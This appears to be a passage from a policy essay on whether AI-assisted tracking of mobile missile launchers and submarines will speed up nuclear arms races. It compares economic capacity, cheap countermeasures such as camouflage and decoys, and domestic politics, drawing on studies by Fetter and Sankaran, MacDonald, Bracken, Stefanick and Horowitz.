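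Militaries also don't have to pay for most of the invention. In the Pilz dataset, companies' share of computing performance rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025. Bracken calls the military use of commercial technology "spin-on" innovation, because it starts in mass markets and moves into defence. He expected rapid progress in tracking mobile missiles because phone makers, ride-hailing companies and developers of driverless cars had already spent billions of dollars on recognising and following moving objects.

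Commercial AI therefore weakens the economic argument by lowering the price of entry, though not equally for every state. Britain can buy computing services from American companies. North Korea can't do so openly, and Pakistan's main weapons laboratory is under heavy American sanctions. Commercial products also lack some of the most useful data, such as sonar recordings of a rival's submarines or pictures of its launchers in their hiding places. A state has to collect these with its own sensors, so large intelligence budgets still matter.

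A country must then fit the technology into its forces, which Perry World House considers a more common source of military advantage than invention. *The Arsenal of Democracy* gives the example of China's Qing dynasty, which began a crash naval programme in the 1870s and had a sizeable modern fleet by 1894, but did not adapt its force to operate the new ships properly. Japan destroyed China's most modern fleet within months.

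The article also describes how Donald Rumsfeld, as US defense secretary in the 2000s, tried to replace heavy land forces with precision weapons, stealth and autonomous systems. According to the article, he had mostly picked the right technologies, but the main programmes arrived years late and far over budget, and the benefits took nearly twenty years to appear. By then China was adopting the same methods. The United States had the money and the technology throughout, but they did not prevent a delay long enough for a rival to catch up.

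### How poor states keep building

North Korea is the hardest country to explain if economic capacity sets the pace. ICAN reports that a military intelligence source told a South Korean newspaper in 2024 that launching one intercontinental missile could cost North Korea about $45 million. The same share of US national income would be more than $40 billion. Yet North Korea keeps testing new missiles. SIPRI estimates that the country has about 60 warheads and enough nuclear material for at least 30 more, and that it is speeding up production of the material.

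One reason is that a dictatorship can impose a burden that voters elsewhere would reject. If ICAN's assumption is right, North Korea spends about 35 percent of its national income on its military, compared with 2.9 percent in Pakistan. A state's economic capacity is partly political, because it depends on how much its rulers can take from everyone else.

Pakistan can't do the same, and it saves money by keeping its aims limited. India's economy is about ten times as large as Pakistan's, but India has only about 20 more warheads. Pakistan needs only enough warheads that an Indian leader could never be confident of destroying them all. Most of its missiles travel on trucks, which cost much less than a fleet of nuclear-powered submarines.

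Poor states can also build missiles that carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, which Kristensen and Korda note may be cheaper than building two separate systems. North Korea and Pakistan both have such missiles, as do China, India and Russia. But these missiles complicate a rival's planning and raise the risk of accidental escalation, since an attack on what appear to be conventional launchers might destroy nuclear weapons and provoke a nuclear response.

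Threatening to use nuclear weapons early costs even less. Pakistan has never promised not to use them first, and it developed a short-range missile, Nasr, to deter an Indian invasion by tanks. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an immediate and automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. Such threats let a small force deter attacks that a richer state might try to stop with conventional weapons. They are also dangerous because they leave less time to discover that a warning is false.

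Bracken describes a related tactic, in which a state sends all its mobile missiles out of their bases at once during a crisis. No country has ever done this. It would protect the missiles and show that the government was willing to risk war, but it could also provoke a rival to attack immediately, especially if the rival could now locate the dispersed launchers.

Poverty has slowed Pakistan's move to a more sophisticated force but has not stopped it from producing simpler weapons. Ababeel, a missile meant to carry several warheads to separate targets, has had only a few successful tests, two of them more than six years apart. Pakistan is also still developing and testing its sea-based weapons.

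### Whether Pakistan and North Korea noticed the threat

In 2020 Bracken offered a different reason why poor states might respond slowly to AI. He wrote that some smaller nuclear powers, including Pakistan and North Korea, were slow to appreciate how better tracking threatened their forces and had failed to see that dispersing their missiles could turn a crisis into a war. If he was right, the delay began because they were slow to recognize these dangers, before either state had to pay for a response. A poor state might have fewer analysts studying foreign technology, but a lack of money would be only part of the explanation.

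North Korea's recent tests make this hard to maintain. It fired missiles from a train in 2021 and from beneath a reservoir in 2022, and both methods make launchers harder to find. Its newest intercontinental missile, Hwasong-20, uses solid fuel, so crews don't have to fuel it before launch and can spend less time in the open. These steps make sense for a state that expects better surveillance, but they are also ordinary missile improvements. Because of that, and because North Korea was working on solid fuel before 2020, the tests can't show when its leaders began to worry about AI.

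Bracken's own report argues that American institutions repeatedly underestimated other countries' technology. It cites North Korea's missiles, hydrogen bomb and smaller warheads, which all arrived sooner than most American experts expected. The belief that North Korea had overlooked improvements in tracking could be another such underestimate.

Pakistan received a more direct warning in May 2025, when Indian conventional weapons hit air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear roles. Its military spending rose by 11 percent that year, largely because of new orders for Chinese aircraft and missiles. Its estimated warhead count stayed at 170, but eight months is too short to judge a nuclear programme, and the count would not show camouflage or new hiding places. Pakistan's purchases show that a poor state can draw on a richer partner's factories, which national income alone does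 not measure.

### Britain's small arsenal and India's larger ambitions

Unlike North Korea, Britain gets few warheads for its money. ICAN estimates that Britain spent $46 billion on nuclear weapons between 2021 and 2025, slightly more than Russia's $43 billion, although Russia has almost twenty times as many usable warheads. Part of the gap comes from Russia's lower wages and the industry it inherited from the Soviet Union. But Britain also puts most of its effort into protecting the missile submarine it always keeps at sea, of which there is at least one at any time, rather than into building more warheads.

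Even that modest aim is difficult. HMS Vanguard, one of Britain's four missile submarines, spent more than seven years in a refit that ended in 2023. Four new submarines will replace the current ones. In 2021 the government raised its limit on warheads from 225 to 260, citing technological threats among its reasons, and Kristensen and Korda expect the stockpile to grow. Britain also plans to buy 12 American F-35A aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs, which will give its air force a nuclear role again from the early 2030s. Like Pakistan, Britain relies on a richer partner, since its submarines carry American-designed Trident missiles.

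Britain could afford more warheads, but so far its leaders have mostly judged that a small force on hidden submarines is enough. That judgement might no longer hold if AI made submarines easier to find, because Britain has no silos or mobile launchers to fall back on.

India has used its growing income to build a different kind of force. It commissioned its third missile submarine in April 2026 and expects a fourth in 2027. These two boats each have eight missile tubes, twice as many as each of the first two. A later class could bring the fleet to six to eight submarines. India has also fielded a longer-range missile, Agni-V, that can carry several warheads. SIPRI reports that India is increasingly focusing on weapons that can reach all of China, while it continues to plan for a conflict with Pakistan.

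India's progress here has also been uneven. The longer-range missile meant for its submarines probably needs more tests before it is ready. But Pakistan, with a tenth of India's income, does not yet have these options.

### Wealth and the kind of race

The contrast between India and Pakistan suggests a better version of the economic argument, in which wealth decides what kind of arms race a state can run but has little influence on whether it runs one. There is some support for this in the fact that the six nuclear-armed states with the largest economies are the only ones that operate nuclear-powered missile submarines. Analysts believe that Israel, one of the other three, can launch nuclear weapons from submarines, but its boats are German-built and conventionally powered.

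If wealth had no influence, the chance that the six owners would be exactly the six richest states would be 1 in 84. That figure is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because striking patterns are easy to find by searching a table after the fact. Russia also inherited its submarine industry from a larger state, so its present income did not pay for all of it. But the pattern has a straightforward explanation. A small group of specialists can build trucks and a few dozen warheads, while a nuclear-powered submarine requires a country to maintain reactors, a shipyard and a trained navy for decades.

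If the same holds for AI, only a few states will be able to search a large country continuously for missiles, and poorer states will mostly concentrate on hiding theirs. The poorer states would not necessarily be slower, because a truck tunnel may take less time to build than a satellite network. The relative cost of hunting and hiding (the cost-exchange ratio) could also favour either side. Cheap commercial AI could let poorer states do some hunting too, for instance if Pakistan used it with purchased satellite images to watch a few Indian missile bases.

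Russia and Britain show that wealth falls far short of determining even the kind of race. Britain's economy is almost 50 percent larger than Russia's, and Britain has easier access to American computing power. Yet Bracken listed Russia, but not Britain, among the states investing heavily in the hunt for moving targets.

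## The case that countermeasures set the pace

A state that learns its rival can find its missiles can hide them better instead of building more. If hiding is cheap and quick, the threat fades before anyone orders a new warhead, and the size of the state's economy hardly matters. On this view, an arms race runs fast only where a countermeasure is missing, slow or refused. Nobody can hide a silo that satellites have already photographed. The Soviet Union could make its submarines quieter, but was slow to do so. The United States could put nuclear missiles on trucks, but has chosen not to.

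In Richardson's equations, a cheap countermeasure weakens a state's reaction to its rival, so states that hide their nuclear weapons well should expand their arsenals slowly. The record gives this some support. Britain and France rely mainly on submarines, and between 2016 and 2026 Britain added ten warheads and France added none. China, India, Pakistan and North Korea rely more on land-based missiles, and their arsenals all grew by roughly a third or more. But those four states also have nuclear-armed rivals nearby, while Britain and France are allied with the United States, so politics could explain the difference instead. The case therefore has to rest mainly on engineering evidence about whether the countermeasures work and what they cost.

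### How satellites would track a mobile launcher

The simplest way to look for a launcher is to photograph it from orbit. Optical satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies, however good their cameras are. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) estimate that both conditions are met over land only about 30 percent of the time. They also checked a year of hourly weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that all four were visible at once for 64 of 8,760 hours.

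Radar works at night and through cloud, so continuous tracking depends on it. A radar satellite can use its own motion to imitate a very large antenna, which gives sharp pictures of the ground. It can also detect moving vehicles by the small change in frequency they add to the echo. A launcher's crew can exploit the limits of both methods. Motion detection loses a truck when it stops, and imaging covers only a small area at its sharpest setting.

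In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 large radar satellites for this job. Fetter and Sankaran report its estimates that the system would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years, and could have taken detailed pictures of a given area only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Reaching 75 percent would have required 88 satellites, at about $1 billion for each additional one.

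Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds 85-kilogram ones for $5 million to $10 million each, but each can survey only about a hundredth as much ground as a satellite in the 2007 study. Matching one of those satellites would therefore take about a hundred of ICEYE's, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion, which is a modest saving at best. The greater benefit is that a hundred satellites spread around the Earth leave shorter gaps between passes.

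Software then has to pick out the launchers, and even a very low error rate can produce many false targets. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that software that mistakes 0.01 percent of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. This implies about a million other vehicles for each launcher. An attacker could not realistically hit all the false targets and would need further evidence to rule most of them out.

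The software may also overstate its own accuracy. The US Air Force trained an experimental program on data from a sensor viewing a missile at an oblique angle, then tested it on data from a sensor pointed almost straight down. The program was right 25 percent of the time but reported a 90 percent success rate.

A hider can cause such errors on purpose. Researchers have found that changes too slight for a person to notice can make software misidentify an object, and that changes that fool one program often fool others. The hider could practise on its own software without seeing the rival's. Researchers have also developed defences, though others have broken many of them. Most of this work predates today's far more capable models, so the tricks may work less well now. But even a much better model needs realistic pictures of camouflaged launchers, and the hider can keep its best camouflage out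 of sight until a war.

### What complete coverage would cost

In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, MacDonald combined these problems in a computer model. The model simulates groups of radar satellites passing over a country and calculates how often they would detect the launchers. It then tracks how the searcher's uncertainty about each launcher's position changes over time. Finally, it plans an attack in which adjacent nuclear explosions cover the area where each launcher might be.

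MacDonald ran the model for attacks on a rival of equal strength and on a weaker one. Useful tracking required 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and the whole system would cost a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald then examined countermeasures and found several that would defeat the system and either cost little or are already available.

These results assume that the searcher depends on radar satellites and that the attacker has to cover whole areas with warheads. They also depend on how launcher crews behave. In a later talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) argued that other researchers had underestimated the difficulty of tracking because they implicitly assumed crews would operate their launchers badly. The finding about price will probably go out of date first, because small satellites keep getting cheaper. The finding about countermeasures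 should last longer, because a cheap radar satellite is no harder to jam than an expensive one.

The Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021), a sample research proposal on the same problem, explains that radar is a weak point because no other satellite sensor can watch a large area at night or under cloud. Jamming the radar in those conditions leaves the searcher unable to watch large areas by satellite. But jamming reveals that someone has something to hide, so a careful state would jam many empty places too. Satellite orbits are also predictable, so crews can drive only during gaps in coverage and stay under cover the rest of the time.

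### A worked example on open ground

Suppose a satellite detects a launcher just before a gap in coverage begins, and the launcher then drives away at 30 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction. During a 20-minute gap it can travel 10 kilometres, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres (π × 10²). If extra satellites cut the gap to 5 minutes, the distance falls to 2.5 kilometres and the area to about 20 square kilometres. Cutting the gap to a quarter of its length reduces the area to a sixteenth, because area grows with the square of distance.

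The hider can undo this improvement with faster trucks and a few decoys. Doubling the speed quadruples the area, and adding three decoys per launcher gives the searcher four vehicles to follow instead of one. Together, these changes restore the factor of sixteen. The last column of the table shows the same contest on a single road, where the launcher can only drive forwards or backwards.

| Case | Farthest the launcher can go | Total area to search, open ground | Total length to search, single road |
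|---|---|---|---|
| 20-minute gap, 30 km/h | 10 km | 314 sq km | 20 km |
| 5-minute gap, 30 km/h | 2.5 km | 20 sq km | 5 km |
| 5-minute gap, 60 km/h | 5 km | 79 sq km | 10 km |
| 5-minute gap, 60 km/h, three decoys | 5 km | 314 sq km | 40 km |

A single road makes the search much easier, because the searcher has to check only 20 kilometres of road instead of 314 square kilometres of open country. But cutting the gap between observations to a quarter then reduces the search by a factor of four, compared with sixteen in open country, and the faster trucks and decoys more than offset this reduction. Most real places fall between these two cases. A dense road network is closer to open country, while mountains and rivers restrict launchers to a few routes but also let them hide in tunnels and under bridges.

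The example assumes that the searcher can't tell decoys from launchers and that the vehicles spread out enough for their circles not to overlap. It also assumes that the satellite finds the launcher again after each gap, which favours the searcher. If the launcher reaches cover before the gap ends, the circle keeps growing. Six 5-minute drives in six gaps add up to 30 minutes of movement, and the area grows to about 707 square kilometres, more than twice the area after a single 20-minute gap. The launcher needs a hiding place about every 2.5 kilometres, and a state can prepare these in peacetime.

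Even a perfect sighting goes out of date while the attacker's missile is in the air. Intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, so a crew that gets a warning and drives off at once can expand the area where the launcher might be to the original 314 square kilometres or more. Sending the missile new coordinates during its flight would solve this, but the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive them, because an enemy might interfere with the signal. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that destroying a launcher confined to one road would take several warheads, perhaps a dozen. If the launcher could use several roads or drive across country, the attacker would need at least several dozen.

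### How hiding on land could fail

These countermeasures protect only launchers that have left their bases. A satellite may still detect crews preparing to leave the garage, even if it cannot track a truck through a forest. Fetter and Sankaran warn that a rival could see these preparations as a brief chance to attack before the launchers scatter. Keeping some launchers out at all times would reduce the danger, but it would wear out crews and vehicles and put nuclear missiles on public roads every day.

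Bracken makes the strongest case against hiding in his study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute. He expects states to track the people around the missiles, which doesn't depend on radar. A launcher needs a crew, guards, commanders and often a separate unit that looks after the warheads. Each of them can give away the launcher's position through a phone or a security camera, even if netting covers the road. Software could learn the force's routines and predict where a launcher will go next, and even where it will go after that.

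MacDonald's model does not settle whether this would work. A phone signal or a hacked camera could redraw the search circle at any moment, even during a gap between satellites. But these methods would have to do so for nearly every launcher at once, and a government can ban phones and rotate routes. Bracken gives reasons to expect progress, mainly the falling price of commercial technology, but does not estimate how many launchers such methods would find.

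The United States now has its own reasons to study how to hide missile launchers. Its army and marines have formed units with conventional missile launchers for the Pacific, and Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, treats their ability to survive Chinese attacks as an open question. Their crews have to stay hidden, just like the crews of the nuclear launchers that the United States would be hunting.

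### Why submarines are hard to find

Because radar barely works through seawater, submarine hunters depend mostly on low-frequency sound. It travels long distances, but the ocean distorts it and growing ship traffic adds background noise. According to Finabel (2026), a European organisation for cooperation between armies, the American network of listening posts on the seabed could at its peak locate a submarine only to within about 97 kilometres. Patrol aircraft then had to search nearly 30,000 square kilometres, an area about the size of Belgium, with floating sonar buoys and magnetic detectors.

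Magnetic detectors work only at short range, because a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of the distance. A sensor has to be 1,000 times as sensitive to detect a submarine ten times as far away. Fetter and Sankaran consider a future quantum sensor with a range of 5 kilometres, compared with a few hundred metres for current ones. American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean and still reach targets in Russia. Watching all of it with these sensors would take millions of floating platforms. Scanning it once a day would take 10,000 drones in the air at all times.

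Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, argues that American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines are likely to remain reliable retaliatory forces for the next 20 years and beyond. Part of his argument is that better software can improve sonar's trade-off between false alarms and missed submarines but can't remove it. A sonar system decides thousands or millions of times an hour whether a sound is a submarine or noise. If it makes a million decisions an hour and wrongly reports a submarine in one of every 10,000, its operators get 100 false alarms an hour. They can reduce false alarms by making the system less sensitive, but then it misses quiet submarines.

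The submarine also moves during the search, sometimes into water that the searcher has just checked. In the standard formula for a random search, the chance of finding it by time t is 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the time needed to sweep the whole area once. That gives 63 percent after one sweep's worth of searching and 95 percent after three. If the searcher has a 95 percent chance of finding each of ten submarines, and the searches are independent, the chance of finding all ten is only about 60 percent. Raising the chance of finding all ten to 99 percent would take almost seven sweeps, and the searcher would have to keep track of every submarine already found until the last one was located.

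The hider can make each step harder. It can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, or jam the searcher's sensors. Powerful sonar that sends out pulses and listens for echoes can find quieter submarines. But a submarine can usually hear the pulses from much farther away than the sonar can detect it, so it has time to leave.

Stefanick also argues that geography favors the defender. China and Russia keep most of their missile submarines in bastions, protected waters near home where aircraft, mines and attack submarines can threaten any hunter. New sensors are easier to install and maintain there than in distant oceans, so the same technology should help the defender sooner than the attacker. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt with, down from 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 to 50 in 2022.

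Warships that guard a bastion are unavailable for other work, and Stefanick expects China and Russia to look for cheaper methods, such as mines and underwater drones. American missile submarines do not need this protection because they are quiet enough to patrol alone.

Sanchez (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a newer study of submarine-detection technologies, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*. Sanchez finds that AI can improve passive sonar, which listens without sending out pulses, but that none of the other technologies examined would improve detection. In an earlier talk on the research, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez explained that quantum sensors and new acoustic sensors don't address the problems that currently limit detection, and that lasers and satellites would need advances far beyond anything now plausible.

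The Belfer Center, in its summary of the article, calls the gain from AI "real, though incremental". As a rough illustration, if AI let each underwater sensor detect submarines from 20 percent farther away, each would cover 44 percent more area. A network that previously needed 1,000 sensors would still need almost 700. That saving would help a navy watching a strait, but it would not make submarines easy to find across an ocean.

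Both researchers rely on public information, which is a serious limit in a field where navies keep their best results secret. Sanchez judges AI by what algorithms have achieved in unclassified work. A secret breakthrough could prove that judgement wrong, and the side trying to hide might not know.

### The case against relying on submarines

One reason for doubt is that a countermeasure can work in principle and still leave a fleet exposed for years. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy noted that the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to the 1980s. The Soviet boats were noisier, and they had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Countermeasures existed, including ways to dampen machinery vibration, but the Stanton Foundation proposal notes that they were difficult to introduce.

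Small fleets are also much easier to find than the average for all submarines suggests. Britain sometimes has only one missile submarine at sea. A hunter would then need to find only that one, and could start looking where it leaves port. Horowitz points out that British and Chinese submarines have to pass through known narrow waters, but he thinks monitoring those waters would need so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well as AI.

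China is building sensors on a large scale. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission in *China's Undersea Strategy* that the country was partway through arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea military power since the Cold War. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a planned five-layer network across the western Pacific, from the seabed to space. Chinese and Russian forces shared tracking data in real time during an exercise near Vladivostok in August 2025.

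The network could challenge American submarines that operate near China. It is weaker evidence that China could find American missile submarines, which have tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean to hide in. If Stefanick is right that such sensors work best close to home, the network may do more to protect Chinese missile submarines from American forces hunting them than to find American ones. The United States can't easily tell which purpose matters more to China, so the US Navy may respond even to a system that restores China's ability to retaliate.

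### Keeping the order to retaliate possible

A hidden missile is useless if nobody can order its launch. The safest countermeasure is spare equipment. Nuclear-armed states run backup networks that use different frequencies and software, so that a single failure or hacked program doesn't disable all of them. Small satellites have made these backups cheaper. Fetter and Sankaran report that a Starlink communications satellite costs about $250,000, compared with about $50 million for each satellite in Iridium, an earlier network. With 30,000 Starlinks in orbit, about two dozen would be high in the sky from any point on Earth. An attacker would have to destroy an enormous number of them to cut off a commander.

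Other countermeasures change who can order a launch, or how quickly. They require few new weapons, so they appeal to a state that feels threatened and is short of money. Britain's sealed letters to its submarine commanders are one example. The Soviet Union went further with a system called Perimeter. According to most accounts Horowitz reviewed, it would check for a reply from the military leadership after detecting a nuclear attack. If none came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. Winter-Levy describes the system as automatic, but experts still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union fully deployed it.

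Delegation means that killing a country's leaders would not prevent retaliation, but it also gives more people, or machines, the chance to make a catastrophic mistake. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the system had malfunctioned and reported a fault instead of an attack, a human check that a fully automatic system would not have had.

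Launch on warning protects silo-based missiles without digging or hiding, but it has the same weakness. To guard against false alarms, the United States requires both satellites and ground radar to detect an attack before it will launch its land-based missiles. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a president would have about 14 minutes to decide after radar confirmed an attack by ordinary Russian missiles. Russian hypersonic glide vehicles fly lower, so radar would detect them later, leaving the president about 2 minutes.

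The quickest response would be to stop waiting for radar. Fetter and Sankaran suggest the United States could instead rely on satellites to detect both the launch and the hot vehicle gliding through the atmosphere. This would restore most of the lost warning time at little cost. But both warnings would then come from infrared sensors in orbit, so a single kind of fault or deception might affect both.

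AI could give leaders more time by recognising a launch sooner. But its designers would have to train it on simulated attacks because there are no real ones, and the simulations might leave out whatever causes the next false alarm.

### Why confident states may automate less

The choice between these options depends partly on how safe a state feels, so Horowitz expects states that trust their ability to retaliate to take fewer risks with AI. The technology offers speed and endurance but reduces reliability somewhat. A state that can absorb an attack and respond the next day gains little from speed and has little reason to accept that risk, while one that expects to lose its missiles within minutes may accept it.

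Horowitz finds some signs of this pattern. American officials have shown little enthusiasm for giving AI a central role in nuclear operations, while Russia has shown interest in uncrewed bombers and in Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. He expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be relatively tempted by automation too, because they may feel highly vulnerable.

Horowitz acknowledges that the evidence is thin. Russia's interest could come from its weaker conventional forces, or from an authoritarian government's distrust of its own soldiers, which he discusses as a separate cause. Some automation could also make retaliation more secure, because an uncrewed submarine that stays at sea for months is harder to catch than one that has to bring its crew home.

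The argument is most worrying when combined with Horowitz's account of how organisations adopt new technology, in which they tend to trust it too much at first and too little after accidents. A government could become afraid of AI-assisted tracking while its own military overrates AI. Cheap camouflage that restores the government's confidence during this period might therefore prevent a dangerous change in launch procedures as well as an order for more missiles.

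### How AI helps the hider

Edward Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* argues that AI improves deception as well as tracking, though accounts of AI-assisted tracking often treat only the seeker's methods as new. Some software can recognise a launcher in a picture, and similar software can produce convincing pictures of launchers that don't exist.

One technique trains two programs against each other. The first makes fakes, the second tries to detect them, and both improve until the fakes are hard to distinguish from the real thing. Bracken expects states to fake images, voices, texts and intercepted messages this way. Faking several kinds of evidence matters because searchers want to combine them, and a false position is much more convincing if a picture, a phone call and a radio signal all point to it.

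Radio signals may be the easiest to fake. Satellites can locate a transmitter by comparing signals received in different places, which could expose a launcher or a mobile command post. Fetter and Sankaran think a state could relatively easily and cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one, and use AI to generate messages that sound authentic.

A state can also make a real launcher look ordinary. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a nuclear missile that would fit inside a vehicle that looked identical to a common articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Even with the sharpest satellite pictures, an analyst could not have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of similar lorries on Soviet roads.

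The seeker can train its software on fakes too, so deception won't always succeed. But the hider can keep its best tricks in reserve, and in a nuclear war the seeker would have almost no time to learn from its mistakes. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke apart as they fell, and the debris confused the American Patriot defence system, though nobody had planned it as a deception. The United States made eleven changes to the software before the system worked against these missiles, and it had time to make them only because the war lasted for weeks.

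### More missiles or better hiding

A rival is likely to respond differently to different countermeasures, and the most useful way to distinguish them is by whether they would also help their owner strike first. Netting only protects missiles, while additional missiles protect the force but also threaten the rival, which feeds the security dilemma.

| Countermeasure | What the rival has to worry about | Likely effect on the race |
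|---|---|---|
| Netting, tunnels, more roads | Almost nothing new | Calms it |
| Quieter submarines | A harder search | Mostly calms it |
| Backup communications | Little, though they also help conventional forces | Mostly calms it |
| Decoys | More targets to cover | Calms it unless the rival buys more warheads |
| Guarded home waters | Mines, drones and attack submarines | Can feed a naval race |
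| Delegated launch or launch on warning | Less time before retaliation | Adds few weapons but raises the risk of accidental war |
| Anti-satellite weapons | Losing its own warning and communications | Feeds it |
| More missiles | A larger force that could strike first | Feeds it |

The main challenge to the idea that countermeasures keep a race slow is Bracken's judgement that states will most likely respond with more missiles. He lists decoys and AI-generated deception as alternatives, but if he is right, governments will often pass over cheaper and less provocative measures.

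On cost alone, the case for hiding launchers is stronger than the case for building more. Suppose a state wants ten launchers to survive an attack. If each has a one in five chance of surviving, the state needs 50. If better tracking reduces that chance to one in twenty, the state needs either 200 launchers or enough netting, tunnels and decoys to restore a one in five chance for the 50 it has.

Fetter and Sankaran's warhead figures support a similar conclusion. An attacker needs 12 warheads to destroy each launcher that is confined to a single road, or 1,200 for 100 launchers. If the launchers can use several roads or drive across country, the attacker needs 36 for each, or 3,600 in total, which is about twice as many as the United States has deployed. Giving the launchers more routes would add as much to the attacker's task as tripling their number, without adding any warheads to the defender's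 arsenal.

Governments may still choose missiles over hiding because they can't check whether hiding works. A general can count missiles but can't know whether a rival's software can detect them under camouflage netting. The rival won't say, and the defender can't tell a successful deception from a failed one until a war begins. That uncertainty discourages an attacker, who needs to find almost every weapon, but it also troubles a defender who plans for the worst case.

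Building more missiles does little to address some of those fears. If a rival finds a flaw that exposes every launcher, such as a communications network it can hack, 200 launchers could be as vulnerable as 50. Extra missiles help most when each one has an independent chance of escaping or forces the attacker to use more warheads.

Fetter and Sankaran conclude that a capable state should be able to defeat persistent tracking with camouflage, concealment and deception. They are less sure that governments will rely on these measures alone rather than also building up their nuclear forces. Engineering alone can't settle what governments will do, because that depends on how much uncertainty a country's leaders will tolerate and who advises them.

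## The case that domestic politics sets the pace

According to the domestic explanation, how fast a government responds to a new threat depends on who makes the decision, who profits from it and what the public will accept. Suppose two governments with equal budgets learn in the same year that a rival can find their missiles, and their engineers recommend the same fix. Differences in these domestic factors would explain why one government has the fix in service three years later while the other is still holding hearings after ten.

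Four mechanisms could produce such a gap. An armed force may have to reorganise before it can use a new technology. Military services, laboratories and contractors push for the programmes they want. Legislatures and local residents can stop a programme or keep it going. Leaders also differ in how much risk they accept, so the same intelligence report can lead one president to order a new weapon and another to wait.

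### Reorganising to use a new technology

According to adoption-capacity theory, how fast a new way of fighting spreads depends on what it costs and how much an armed force has to change to use it. The cost is usually lower if companies already develop the technology for civilian customers. The change is harder if it alters what the force regards as its main job or lowers the standing of the people who run it. Horowitz (2018) applied this theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*.

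The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was also the best in the world at using battleships, so it saw the carrier's planes mainly as spotters for battleship guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships. They turned carriers into floating airfields that could attack on their own, and Britain fell behind them.

AI projects also differ in whether they threaten high-status jobs. Project Maven, an American programme to analyse drone video automatically, was relatively easy to adopt because it threatened none. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier without a pilot, might have changed who had influence in naval aviation, and the US military did not fund its production. Horowitz blames bureaucratic resistance, though a navy can also turn down a drone because of its price or doubts about its performance.

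Software that searches satellite pictures for mobile launchers resembles Maven in that it automates work analysts already do. Sending a nuclear missile after a launcher that moved ten minutes ago would be a much bigger change, because nuclear planners usually choose their targets in advance. The theory therefore suggests that a state will get better at finding launchers well before it can act on what it finds. Hiding missiles may also require reorganisation, since an air force that has always kept them in silos would need drivers, guards and field commanders to put them on roads.

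### Where new weapons come from

In *Innovation and the Arms Race*, a comparison of American and Soviet decisions on nuclear weapons, Evangelista argues that new weapons in the United States usually begin with researchers and officers. They promote an idea until it has strong support inside the bureaucracy, and its supporters then justify it by pointing to a foreign threat. *Technological innovation and the arms race*, a Cornell thesis, describes this sequence in the development of short-range nuclear weapons in the 1950s and suggests that the neutron bomb followed a similar path.

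Soviet innovation came from the top. *How technology fuels the arms race* (1988) explains that secrecy kept Soviet researchers apart and gave them little chance to propose anything new. But once the leadership decided to respond to an American weapon, it could concentrate resources and mass-produce the response. In Richardson's equations, the American pattern mostly raises the constant, the rate at which a state would build regardless of its rival, while the Soviet pattern raises how strongly a state reacts to its rival. If that is right, American restraint would have slowed the Soviet Union more than Soviet restraint would have slowed the United States. The Cornell thesis proposed a trade in which the United States would hold back new technology and the Soviet Union would give up some of its advantage in numbers.

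The comparison covers only two countries, and they differed in much more than how they organised research. Soviet industry was set up to mass-produce simple goods and had trouble with microelectronics and computers, so economics could explain some of the same record.

### Thirty years without a mobile missile

The clearest test of the domestic explanation is mobile basing for land-based missiles, a countermeasure that the United States studied from the early 1960s to the early 1990s and never deployed. By 1981 many people expected the Soviet Union to be able to destroy about 90 percent of America's land-based missiles in their silos within a few years, according to Medalia's report to Congress, *MX Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Program* (1981). Moving the missiles around was the obvious answer. The air force had begun developing a new ten-warhead missile, the MX, partly for that purpose,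 and it considered more than 30 ways of basing it. The table lists the main proposals, drawn from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Peacekeeper by Fits and Starts* (2019).

| Date of proposal | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1961 | Put some Minuteman missiles on trains | The government cancelled the funding in 1961, citing cost and doubts about the need |
| 1976 | Put the MX in existing silos for the time being | Congress refused and asked for trenches or shelters |
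| 1979 | Move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters | President Reagan rejected the plan in 1981 |
| 1982 | "Dense Pack": build 100 silos so close together that the first explosions would disable the warheads behind them | Congress refused to fund it |
| 1983 | Put a small one-warhead missile, "Midgetman", on armoured trucks | President Bush chose silos for it in 1991, and the government cancelled it in 1992 |
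| 1986 | Put 50 MX missiles on 25 trains that would leave their bases in a crisis | President Bush ended the programme in 1991 |

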